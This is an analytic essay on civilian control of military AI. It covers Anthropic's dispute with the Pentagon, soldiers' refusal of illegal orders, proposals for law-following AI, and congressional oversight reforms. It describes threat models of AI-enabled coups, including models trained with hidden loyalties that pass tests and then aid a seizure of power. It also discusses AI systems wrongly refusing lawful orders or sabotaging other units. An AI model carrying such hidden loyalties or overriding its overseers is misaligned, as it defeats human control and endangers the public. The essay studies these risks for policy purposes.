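Ashley Deeks sees technology companies as a possible informal check on the double black box, because they know how their models work and the military needs their cooperation. Faiza Patel replies that their commercial interests make them unlikely to act as one.

Anthropic's refusal is good evidence for Deeks's argument because it was expensive. The company estimated that the government's measures, if they all stayed in place, could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. A company thinking only about its next contract would have signed. But refusing also brought some commercial benefit. Liang reports that Claude overtook OpenAI's ChatGPT in mobile app downloads for the first time after the Pentagon's decision.

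Later events support Patel. OpenAI reached its own agreement the same day, so the Pentagon still had a supplier. Any company that considers refusing now also knows that it may lose far more than one contract. One company's withdrawal may also achieve little. After thousands of its employees protested in 2018 against its work on Project Maven, Google let the contract lapse, but other companies took over and the programme continued to grow.

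Employees may be more willing than their employers to object. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that people who worked at OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, a direct competitor. They filed it in a personal capacity, and it did not require their companies to change anything.

A company also has little chance of noticing misuse of its model on a classified network. Anthropic could object to a contract's wording before signing it, but it could not read the Pentagon's prompts. If officers had used Claude to select targets without human review, the company might have first learned of it from press reports.

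Companies are therefore more useful for warning legislators and voters during negotiations than for checking military operations. By refusing in public, Anthropic told them that the Pentagon wanted to remove limits on two contentious uses, and that Congress had done little to regulate either. Legislators can act on that warning without agreeing with the company. Giving companies a lasting power to block military policy would be harder to defend, because Musk could use it as easily as Amodei, and voters can't remove either of them.

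## What if the civilian leader misuses an obedient AI force?

Voters can remove a president, but they have to wait for an election, and a president might use the armed forces to avoid one. Most theories of civilian control barely address this problem. They focus on how elected civilians get soldiers to obey, and largely assume that the civilians act within the law. If a president orders soldiers to arrest the opposition, those who comply would seem to be "working" under Peter Feaver's theory, and those who refuse would seem to be "shirking." A perfectly obedient force would serve a president who wanted to stay in power illegally as well as it would serve any other.

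Human armed forces are never perfectly obedient. That is usually a problem for civilian control, but it also protects voters from a leader who turns the armed forces against them. An AI force might not offer the same protection.

### How soldiers limit a leader

Soldiers must refuse orders that are plainly criminal. In 1969 the US Court of Military Appeals ruled on the case of Charles Keenan, a marine who had shot a Vietnamese man on a superior's orders. It held that obeying orders is no defence if "a man of ordinary sense and understanding" would know that the order was illegal. FIRE, an American free-speech group, notes that military courts presume an order to be lawful unless it is "patently illegal", such as an order to commit a crime. The duty to refuse therefore covers an order to shoot prisoners, but it gives much less guidance on an order whose legality lawyers dispute. A soldier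 who refuses such an order can go to prison if it turns out to be lawful.

A few refusals may not prevent a crime. At My Lai in 1968, several American soldiers refused to shoot Vietnamese villagers, but others killed hundreds. Refusal is a bigger obstacle when a leader needs many people to cooperate, and some of them may also talk, as Sergeant Franks did about the raids on North Vietnam. Suppose each person who knows about an illegal operation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one of them does is about 86 per cent if 2,000 people know (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰) and 2 per cent if 20 know. The 1 in 1,000 is made up, but American targeting staffs numbered roughly 2,000 in Iraq in 2003 and roughly 20 in recent exercises with Maven.

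Soldiers also act on what they expect other soldiers to do. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who interviewed participants in Ghana's coups for *Seizing Power* (2014), argues that officers mostly want to avoid fighting one another, so they join the side they expect to win. Plotters seize radio stations to make their victory look certain. The same reasoning applies when an elected leader sends troops against a parliament, because an officer who expects others to refuse has less to fear from refusing.

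South Korea came close to such a crackdown on the night of 3 December 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, banned political activity and sent troops to the National Assembly, which could end martial law by majority vote. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who led the army's special forces, testified that Yoon phoned and told him to break down the doors and drag the legislators out before enough of them gathered to vote. Yoon denied giving that order. Kwak consulted the commander at the scene, who objected, and the soldiers did not remove the legislators. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun testified that he told reinforcements to stop before they crossed a bridge to the Assembly.

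At about one in the morning, 190 legislators voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon complied a few hours later. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it credited the citizens who had resisted and the soldiers and police who had carried out their orders passively. Few of those soldiers openly mutinied. They mostly hesitated, asked questions and moved slowly, which Feaver would call foot-dragging.

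An officer's refusal doesn't always stop an order from being carried out. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Group Army against protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him, and other commanders led the troops into the city. The Chinese leadership had two weeks to find officers who would obey, while Yoon had only a few hours.

### The American argument over unlawful orders

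Americans have been arguing about the duty to refuse illegal orders since 18 November 2025, when six Democratic members of Congress released a video addressed to serving personnel. All six were veterans of the armed forces or intelligence services. Senator Mark Kelly, a retired navy captain, said in the video, "You can refuse illegal orders." By then, President Trump had been sending National Guard troops into American cities, and the armed forces had been killing people on boats that the administration accused of smuggling drugs.

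Trump accused the six of sedition, but experts quoted in *Donald Trump said Democrats’ call to military amounts to sedition* (Jacobson, 2025) doubted that the video was seditious. In *30-Year JAG Veteran Schools Democrats for Video Calling for Sedition*, Stimson (2025), a former military lawyer, called the video insubordinate and ignorant. *When Lawmakers Lecture the Military* (2025) was milder, arguing that the video stated the law correctly but invited confusion. The video did not name any particular order, so a young soldier might have wondered which orders the legislators meant. But Just Security's *Lessons from the Pentagon’s Empty Case Against Mark Kelly* argues that the video could not have incited disobedience precisely because it named no order, since nobody can disobey an order that has not been given.

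One of the boat strikes shows how quickly even a textbook case of an illegal order can become disputed. According to press reports, a second strike on 2 September 2025 killed survivors clinging to the wreckage of their boat. The Pentagon's manual on the law of war uses firing on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order, but the administration maintained that the second strike was lawful.

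In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth censured Kelly and began proceedings that could reduce his retirement rank and pay. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) blocked both actions in February. Judge Richard Leon wrote that no court had ever applied the limits on serving soldiers' speech to retired ones, let alone to a retired officer who helps to oversee the military in Congress. That month a grand jury declined to indict the six. Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* (2026) reported that two of the three judges at an appeal hearing in May seemed likely to side with Kelly.

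Senior officers were getting more discreet advice. According to a CNN report quoted in AlterNet's *Top Joint Chiefs lawyer gives guidance on how to respond*, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Dan Caine, asked his top lawyer about such orders after seeing the video. The lawyer, Brigadier General Eric Widmar, said that a commander who received an unlawful order should ask to retire rather than resign in protest or try to get fired. This would keep officers out of politics, as Samuel Huntington wanted. However, other officers might never learn that a colleague had refused, and according to Singh, knowing this would encourage them to refuse too. The president could also appoint a more willing successor.

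### Could AI replace the people a coup needs?

Anyone seizing power has always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers, police and officials. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that if AI can do those people's work, a small group could seize power without persuading them. The AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) begins with how people stage coups without AI, which is useful background because the argument depends on what AI would change.

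The paper identifies three main ways the danger could arise. The leader of a government or a company could openly deploy AI loyal to that leader alone. Someone could also hide a loyalty in a model during training, so that it behaved normally in tests and daily use until it was time to help with a coup. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or cyber attacks. The possible plotters it considers include military officers and the heads of AI companies as well as presidents.

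The weakest assumption is that AI can replace enough people. It will probably take over desk work first, such as planning an operation, monitoring phone calls or breaking into networks. Yoon's plan failed because soldiers would not drag people out of a building. No army is known to have machines that could clear hundreds of people from a parliament and then guard it for weeks. Armed drones could kill legislators but couldn't easily arrest them, and a massacre would probably turn many of the leader's remaining supporters against him. People would also have to arm and repair the drones.

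AI can weaken an army's resistance to illegal orders without replacing most of its people. In a simple model based on the sociologist Mark Granovetter's work on collective behaviour, ten commanders receive an illegal order. The first will refuse whatever the others do, the second will refuse if one other commander has, the third if two have, and so on, so all ten refuse. If a machine that always obeys replaces the first commander, none of the other nine will refuse, although their opinions have not changed. Real armies are less tidy, but the model suggests that the effect of AI depends heavily on which people it replaces.

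It is also hard to say how soon this could happen. Davidson and his co-authors are mainly concerned with AI that outperforms the best human experts at the relevant tasks, and they think it could arrive within a few years. Even if it does arrive that soon, armed forces would have to buy it, connect it to weapons and learn to depend on it, which usually takes much longer. The delay would give legislators time to act. But each step would probably have an ordinary justification, such as saving money or keeping soldiers out of danger, so there might never be an obvious moment to object.

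The argument also assumes that the AI would do what the plotters wanted. In a comment on the LessWrong post of *AI-enabled coups*, a reader points out that a leader who relied on AI to seize power could not easily use people to keep the AI in check, and might lose power to it. That risk might make a prudent leader hesitate, but it offers little reassurance to everyone else, who would be ruled by either the leader or the AI.

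### AI that refuses illegal orders

If AI takes over work that soldiers and officials might have refused to do, its designers could make it refuse too. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that AI agents in sensitive government roles should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. These agents would refuse illegal orders and refuse to use illegal means to carry out legal ones. The article calls the alternative an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when getting caught would hurt its boss.

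In one of the article's hypothetical scenarios, set in 2032, a president who is losing her re-election campaign secretly orders a team of military cyber agents to assassinate her opponent. She gives the order through an AI adviser, so no officer hears it. Human officers would have had a strong personal reason to refuse, because they could have gone to prison, but a machine has no fear of prosecution. Officers' fear of prosecution has mattered more since 2024, when the Supreme Court held that presidents cannot be prosecuted for using their exclusive constitutional powers.

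O'Keefe and his co-authors borrow two ideas from legal philosophy. Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who sees the law only as a set of penalties to avoid, much like an officer in Feaver's model. H.L.A. Hart described people who accept a rule as a standard for their own conduct. Designers can't deter a machine with prison, but they could try to make it behave as if it accepted the law in Hart's sense.

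Such a system could have advantages over human soldiers. If every copy refused the same order, a leader could not do what the Chinese leadership did in 1989 and look for a more obedient unit. A machine's refusal might also persuade hesitant human commanders to refuse. And its limits would have more legitimacy than an AI company's usage terms. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AI that follows its designers' moral views, since elected legislatures make laws and nobody elects designers.

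Someone would have to check that the system refuses illegal orders. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want the government to verify this before it entrusts AI agents with power. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, examines separately whether the law can impose duties on a machine and whether engineers can build one that reliably fulfils them. Building one seems harder, because a model might refuse every illegal order in a test and still obey one later. A president could also have the model retrained, or replace it with one that would obey illegal orders. To prevent this, someone outside the president's control would have to be able to block or at least detect changes. *Law-Following AI* suggests that Congress could require the government to run its agents only on chips that reject uncertified ones. That would give considerable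 power to whoever issued the certificates.

### Who decides what is legal?

A law-following system that relied on its own reading of the law might act on an eccentric theory that no judge shares. It could instead predict what a court would decide, which *Law-Following AI* presents as the more appealing option. But many questions about military operations never reach a court, and courts can disagree. In 2025 one federal appeals court let Trump keep control of National Guard troops in Los Angeles, while another refused to let him deploy the Guard in Illinois. The Supreme Court didn't rule against him in the Illinois case until December, so a system asked to plan a deployment that October could have found respectable support for calling it lawful or unlawful.

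The president's lawyers could also decide what is lawful. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel already issues legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. In 2002 it told the CIA that waterboarding was lawful, a view the department later withdrew. An AI system that accepted such opinions would have helped with the interrogations, and it would offer little protection against any president who could find a cooperative lawyer. But a system that rejected them might intrude on the president's constitutional authority. *Law-Following AI* leaves open whether it would.

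Judges could also gain too much power. If one district judge's ruling changed the behaviour of every government agent overnight, a mistake could spread much further than it does now. The article suggests sending such disputes to a panel of district judges chosen at random nationwide. That could work for a rule about domestic surveillance, but it would be too slow for a commander under fire.

### When the system is wrong in battle

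Wrongful refusals could easily outnumber correct ones, because most military orders are legal. Suppose a system receives 100,000 orders, of which ten are plainly illegal. If it refuses nine of those and one in every 1,000 lawful orders, it will make about 100 wrongful refusals and nine correct ones, and commanders would soon ignore or disable it. If it refused only in the clearest cases, it might catch just five illegal orders but wrongly refuse only one lawful order. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a reason to confine refusal to patently illegal orders, which is roughly the standard for human soldiers.

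A wrongful refusal could kill the people the system was supposed to defend, for example if the system declined to shoot down an incoming missile. An enemy who knew the rules could provoke refusals by putting medical markings on ammunition trucks. Participants in the workshop on law-following AI worried more generally that automated compliance could be too rigid, since legislators often write laws without expecting them to be enforced perfectly.

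The orders that matter most for preventing a coup are usually less urgent than battlefield orders. For example, no lawful emergency requires a machine to arrest legislators within seconds. A government could therefore have its systems apply strict rules to operations against its own citizens and institutions, and refer doubtful battlefield orders to a human officer whenever there is time.

A clever leader would try to avoid an obviously illegal order. He might order one system to jam phones around the parliament, another to close the bridges and a third to identify "terrorists" inside. Each order might look lawful to a system with no information about the others. The soldiers in Seoul knew they were facing a parliament, but an AI system has only the information its operators and sensors provide.

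### Is refusal a breach of civilian control?

Feaver's principle that civilians have the right to be wrong covers foolish orders but not illegal ones. A machine that refuses a president's illegal order is obeying a decision that elected civilians in Congress made. If it refuses a lawful order because the order seems unwise or cruel, it is shirking, and its designers have taken the decision away from elected officials.

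What the system does after refusing also matters. Declining a task and recording the order would leave people in charge. Locking the president out of the network or sabotaging other units would be much more dangerous, because a mistaken machine could then carry out a coup of its own. A refusal can be useful even if it doesn't stop the leader, because the leader would then have to ask people, who could also refuse. With nuclear weapons, where the president alone may order a launch, those people might have only minutes to decide.

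### Loyalty to a person, an office or a constitution

German soldiers after August 1934 swore unconditional obedience to Adolf Hitler by name. American officers swear to support and defend the Constitution, and their oath does not mention the president. Enlisted soldiers swear to defend the Constitution too, but they also promise to obey the president's orders, subject to military law. An AI system cannot take a meaningful oath, but its designers still have to decide whose orders it accepts and when.

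| Situation | Loyal to the leader | Loyal to the office | Loyal to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader loses an election | Goes on obeying the loser | Obeys the winner once the new term begins | Obeys the winner once the new term begins |
| The leader orders the arrest of legislators for opposing him | Obeys | Obeys | Refuses |
| The leader gives a lawful but foolish order | Obeys | Obeys | Obeys |
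| Lawyers disagree about whether an order is legal | Obeys | Obeys | Depends on whose interpretation it must accept |

Armed forces that are loyal to a person are incompatible with civilian control, because an election would no longer transfer command of them. Loyalty to an office solves that problem, but it would let the officeholder use the armed forces to abolish the next election. Civilian control therefore requires loyalty to the constitution, which includes obeying the officeholder's lawful orders.

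Loyalty to the constitution can also be dangerous, since armies have often overthrown elected governments in its name. Chile's generals justified their 1973 coup by saying that President Allende had broken the constitution. The safer version requires soldiers and machines to accept the decisions of the institutions that settle constitutional disputes, usually courts and legislatures, rather than act on their own interpretations. Some participants in the workshop discussed giving AI systems a broader duty to balance the interests of several parties, possibly including "the Constitution" itself. That might produce more thoughtful decisions, but it would also give AI systems much of the discretion that Chile's generals claimed.

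A disputed election would be the hardest test, because both candidates might claim to be the lawful commander. Designers would have to specify in advance whose decision about the winner the system accepts. In the United States, Congress counts the electoral votes, and the outgoing president's term ends at noon on 20 January. A military AI system could be built to stop accepting that president's orders then, with or without the president's consent.

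## Which reforms would extend civilian control, and would they work?

A military AI system will stop accepting a president's orders when his term ends only if someone builds it to do so and someone else verifies that it will. Most reform proposals concern this second step. Several come from Ashley Deeks, who points out that so far only the executive branch has set substantive rules for its own use of AI in national security.

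### A covert action law for AI

Deeks wants Congress to pass a framework statute for high-risk national security AI. As Patel describes it, the statute would restrict what the executive may do with such systems and require reports like those on covert action. The executive would also have to notify Congress of certain decisions, as presidents must under the War Powers Resolution when they send troops into hostilities. If Congress can't agree on the full framework, Deeks writes in Just Security, it should at least require the reports. Malik and colleagues propose a narrower version of the same idea, a 72-hour notice for autonomous cyber weapons.

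The statute would help most with systems that legislators have never heard of. The covert action law has kept legislators informed fairly well, despite failures such as Iran-Contra.

The War Powers Resolution is a more worrying precedent, because it depends on the word "hostilities" but never defines it. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its bombing of Libya did not amount to hostilities, partly because American troops were in little danger. The Trump administration argued much the same in 2025 about its strikes on boats. An autonomous weapon puts even fewer troops in danger, and officials could interpret "high-risk" just as narrowly. Congress could make this harder by listing the uses it wants to cover, such as selecting targets, recommending them for strikes and attacking foreign networks.

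Patel also doubts that members of Congress and their staff have the expertise to evaluate the information they receive. Legislators might need case studies or simulations to understand a system.

### A committee with its own experts

To address the shortage of expertise, Deeks proposes a joint House and Senate committee on AI, with permanent staff and a subcommittee on national security. It would serve partly as an in-house think tank. It could also track an AI system that moves between military and intelligence work, which different committees now oversee.

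Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which prompted the coded locks on nuclear weapons, had expert staff and, unusually for a joint committee, could send bills to both chambers. But it also promoted nuclear power, and critics thought it was too close to the industry and the agency it supervised. Congress abolished it in 1977 and divided its work among other committees.

Congress created a think tank, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1972. In 1988 the office warned that the software for President Reagan's planned missile shield might well fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a war. Legislators need this kind of advice about military AI. A new Republican majority closed the office in 1995 to save about $20 million a year.

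Existing committees would probably resist giving up any of their jurisdiction to a new committee. If they kept control of the money, they could ignore the new committee's experts, as the appropriators ignored the Senate Intelligence Committee over a secret satellite programme.

### Review inside the executive branch

Deeks thinks officials from several agencies should review high-risk AI tools, whether or not Congress acts. Government lawyers would join early enough to question whether to use a model at all and what data it should rely on. Officials from other departments would have less reason to want a system approved than the Pentagon's AI office, which also promotes the technology.

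Her model is the process that Presidents Obama and Biden used for targeted killings. Obama's 2013 rules for strikes outside war zones required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be hurt. Lawyers and senior officials from several agencies reviewed the proposals, and the president settled disagreements. In January 2015, a drone strike near the Afghanistan-Pakistan border nonetheless killed two hostages, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto. Officials had watched the site for hundreds of hours without learning that the hostages were there. A demanding standard could not make up for missing evidence, and reviewers would not have learned from it that a building in Minab had become a school.

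Presidents can also discard such rules. President Trump relaxed them in 2017, Biden tightened them in 2022, and Trump relaxed them again in 2025. Obama had also ordered the government to publish a yearly count of civilians killed in strikes outside war zones. Trump cancelled that order in 2019, but the Pentagon kept producing a separate annual report on civilian casualties because Congress had required it by law.

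### A board with access to secrets

Deeks also suggests an expert board, perhaps modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which Congress created on the advice of the 9/11 Commission. That board's members can read classified files. Their 2014 report found little value in the bulk collection of telephone records, and was blunter than anything Congress had received from the agencies themselves. Patel considers this kind of oversight critical, but says a board would need a much wider remit and more money to cover national security AI.

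The board's recent history is discouraging. On 21 January 2025 the White House asked two Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, to resign within two days, and dismissed them when they did not, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). Trump's dismissals left one member, the Republican Beth Williams. The board needs three for a quorum (EPIC, a privacy group, 2025). Williams described a limited "sub-quorum" workload in Privacy Daily's *Fired Democratic PCLOB Member Considering Legal Action* (2025).

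LeBlanc and Felten sued. Their case went to Judge Reggie Walton, who had caught the NSA breaking the surveillance court's rules in 2009.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2025 | Walton ruled the dismissals unlawful and ordered the board to reinstate both members |
| 1 July 2025 | The D.C. Circuit suspended his order |
| 1 October 2025 | The D.C. Circuit put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* |
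| 29 June 2026 | The Supreme Court ruled in *Slaughter* that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without cause |

Walton had warned that a power to dismiss members at will would make them "beholden to the very authority" they oversee, quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. The Supreme Court's 6–3 decision overruled a 1935 precedent, though Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Reshapes Independent Agency Removals, Carves Out Fed* (2026) notes an exception for the central bank. In mid-November 2026 the dispute over the privacy board was still before the courts. *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the judges to side with the board's members.

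Supporters of the board's independence can still argue that it differs from the trade commission, because the board only investigates and advises, while the commission regulates businesses. But the statute that created the board never expressly limits the president's power to remove its members. Congress therefore cannot count on a new AI board in the executive branch staying independent.

Inspectors general have the same problem. Since 2022 the law has required a president to give Congress specific reasons 30 days before dismissing one. Trump ignored this in January 2025. A judge declined to reinstate the inspectors who sued, because Trump could send Congress the required notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. Liberal Currents' *Guardrails for Democracy* (2026) proposes fixed terms, dismissal only for cause, and court-appointed temporary inspectors for posts left empty for more than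 120 days. It argues that these changes could survive in court because inspectors general recommend and inform but do not make policy.

Congress could instead protect the board from the president by putting it in the legislative branch, beside the Government Accountability Office (GAO), whose head he cannot dismiss. But access would then be harder to get. Liberal Currents reports that the White House budget office told GAO that agencies would cooperate with its audits only if this did not unduly impede the president's priorities. Under a 1986 Supreme Court ruling, Congress also can't give executive powers to an official whom it can remove, so a board that belonged to Congress could only investigate and report. A board inside the executive branch could have the power to halt a weapon, but the president could probably replace its members.

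### Minimum staffing and public lists

After the cuts GAO documented at the Pentagon's test office and its responsible-AI office, the simplest reform is to set a minimum staff size. Patel wants Congress to set staffing levels for oversight offices, with some staff assigned to evaluate AI. She also suggests tying the offices' funding to an agency's AI spending and having the offices answer directly to congressional committees.

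Since 2006 Congress has required the navy to keep at least 11 aircraft carriers. The navy has mostly done so, though Congress let the number fall to ten for several years when a new ship was late. A staffing minimum would be harder to enforce because the military can do without people more easily than ships. Most of the responsible-AI office's authorised posts were empty, so a useful law would require a minimum number of filled posts. Even then, it wouldn't ensure that the staff were competent, and engineers who understand these models can earn far more at the companies that build them.

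Patel also wants the government to publish more about the AI that the agencies use. An October 2024 memorandum from President Biden required national security agencies to list their "high-impact" AI systems every year, but not to publish the lists. She suggests releasing unclassified summaries so that outsiders would at least know what to ask about. Deeks wants officials to go further and explain publicly why they use AI in decisions, how they test it and how they train people not to over-trust it. Patel expects secretive agencies to resist, and warns that the explanations could be boilerplate.

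Civilian agencies' lists of their AI uses have been a weak precedent. In 2023 GAO found incomplete or inaccurate information in 15 of the 20 lists it examined. The public has learned far more from the surveillance court's published opinions, partly because judges wrote them to decide real disputes and had to explain what the agencies had done wrong.

A military summary also has to be vague enough to publish, so numbers might work better than descriptions. Suppose the Pentagon disclosed that it had 12 systems that recommend targets, that independent testers had examined nine, and that someone was continuously monitoring seven. An enemy would learn little from this, but a legislator could ask about the five systems without continuous monitoring. Congress would need to require these disclosures by statute, since a later president can withdraw a memorandum.

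### Inspectors inside the programme

All these reforms leave civilians dependent on what a programme's staff choose to send them. An inspector based inside the programme could attend its meetings, read its test data and talk to its engineers, while reporting to someone outside it.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at American power plants since the late 1970s, and moves them every few years to keep them from growing too close to the operators. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Resident inspectors had known about acid deposits but had not realized how serious they were. Inspectors can see a problem and still fail to recognize its importance, especially after hearing for years that it is normal.

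AI companies began a similar experiment in late 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from the nonprofit METR. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions. The same reasoning would suit a defence ministry. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic kept the power to require redactions.

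Anthropic soon used that power heavily. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states its main conclusions about risk freely but discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose redactions and say whether its findings depended on them, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

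OpenAI followed in November with narrower arrangements for four organisations, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six from one of them will work at the company for four months under "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes another pilot, which lasts six weeks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short, but welcomes it because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything.

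A military inspector should not depend on that sort of goodwill. Congress could guarantee access by law and let the Pentagon censor only what the inspector publishes, not what cleared legislators read. METR's right to disclose redactions is also worth copying. The defence secretary can already block some of the inspector general's inquiries to protect sensitive plans or intelligence, but Congress must then receive an explanation. An inspector inside an AI programme could likewise be required to report every refusal and say whether it affected the findings.

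Commanders will object that giving an inspector access adds a possible source of leaks, and that engineers may stop writing down their doubts if the inspector can read them. The second risk is probably more serious, because the inspector's value depends on candid records.

### One mistaken strike

These reforms differ in timing, as a hypothetical case shows. On 1 March, officials approve a drone that finds and attacks mobile missile launchers without further human authorization. In trials, 2% of the targets it selected were not launchers.

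On 1 June the supplier updates the software so that it can recognise launchers under tarpaulins. The programme office calls the change minor and skips a new review. The software now gets eight of every 100 choices wrong, mostly by mistaking covered lorries for launchers. On 10 August the drone destroys a lorry full of irrigation pipes and kills five people. Its unit reports a destroyed launcher, but in October a journalist finds the victims' families.

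Under current rules, the defence committees would learn of the approval from an annual report and would probably learn of the mistake from the journalist. The table is based on a hypothetical framework statute that requires notice within 48 hours of an approval, a substantial change or a suspected civilian death.

| Reform | Approval in March | Update in June | Strike in August |
|---|---|---|---|
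| Framework statute | Committees learn by 3 March | Nothing, because the office called the change minor | Nothing until someone suspects a mistake |
| Joint committee | Its experts can question the test results | Nothing, unless they ask about updates | Better questions once the story is out |
| Executive review | Other agencies see the tests beforehand | They learn of it if they demanded to see every update | They can investigate, but Congress may hear nothing |
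| Oversight board | Nothing automatically | Nothing automatically | A thorough report, perhaps a year later |
| Minimum staffing | Testers have time for harder trials | Testers find the new errors if the office sends them the update | The inspector general has people to investigate |
| Published summary | One more system in the next yearly count | Nothing | The journalist knows that such systems exist |
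| Embedded inspector | Reads the full test data | Sees the change and can ask for new trials within days | Can compare the video with the unit's report within days |

The best chance to save the five people came in June. If testers had given both versions the same 200 choices, they could have expected about four mistakes from the old software and 16 from the new. An embedded inspector could have reported this increase to the committees about two months before the strike. A better-staffed test office could also have found it, but only if the programme office had sent over the update.

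Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that testing only the finished version of a commercial model could not have caught incidents such as the breach of Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. The drone's problem arose after the test, but a single inspection would also have missed it because it checks the system at only one point in time.

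Congress could fix the framework statute by requiring notice of every update that affects how a weapon recognises targets, with error rates from before and after the update. The programme office could then no longer avoid giving notice by calling a change minor. But if the Pentagon updated 50 such systems monthly, the committees would receive 600 notices a year, and they would need the joint committee's experts, or people with similar expertise, to read them.

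### Would legislators use the powers?

Congress already has many powers over the Pentagon that it seldom uses. According to Patel, Deeks fears that legislators will have little interest in supervising military AI because both parties believe the United States needs it to win a new cold war with China. A member who delays a weapon risks blame if China fields one first, and will probably get little credit if an inspector corrects a fault, because few voters will hear about it.

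Public opinion puts only limited pressure the other way. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, published in May 2026, the polling firm Ipsos asked 9,000 people in nine countries to rate how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. In every country, the lowest-rated use was a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89. People rated AI that identifies potential targets for air strikes, as Maven does, as more appropriate.

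People's views of AI in general predicted their answers best. Each extra point on a scale of how much they thought AI would benefit society was associated with 0.45 of a point more support for its military use. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions predicted opposition to the fully autonomous system, but was almost unrelated to support for the six uses overall. People who saw more danger in AI were slightly more favourable to military AI. They may think their own country needs it because its rivals will have it, though the survey can't establish this.

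The interviews took place in January, before the war with Iran and the strike on the school in Minab, so attitudes may have changed since. The survey also asked whether these uses were appropriate, not whether legislators should inspect them. Someone can approve of AI that finds targets and still want an independent person to check how often it is wrong. But a politician looking for an issue would find the public more alarmed by autonomous weapons than by an unreviewed software update.

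Rivalry with China could also become an argument for oversight, since a weapon that fails in battle deters no one. Republicans on the Senate Armed Services Committee have already accepted requirements for records and off switches. Support for the oversight bodies themselves has been more partisan. *Wyden Leads 11 Members of Congress Urging Appeals Court to Uphold Independence* (2025), from Senator Ron Wyden's office, lists only Democrats among the legislators who backed the privacy board in court.

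Congress can force itself to review a power by giving it an expiry date. It ended the bulk collection of telephone records in June 2015 partly because the section of the Patriot Act behind the programme was expiring, so Congress had to act or let the section lapse. Authority to field autonomous weapons could also expire every few years unless Congress renewed it. The Pentagon would object that a deadlock over an unrelated issue might disarm troops during a war, so the law would need an extension for weapons already in combat. Renewal can also become routine, as it did when Congress extended the same section of the Patriot Act in 2011.
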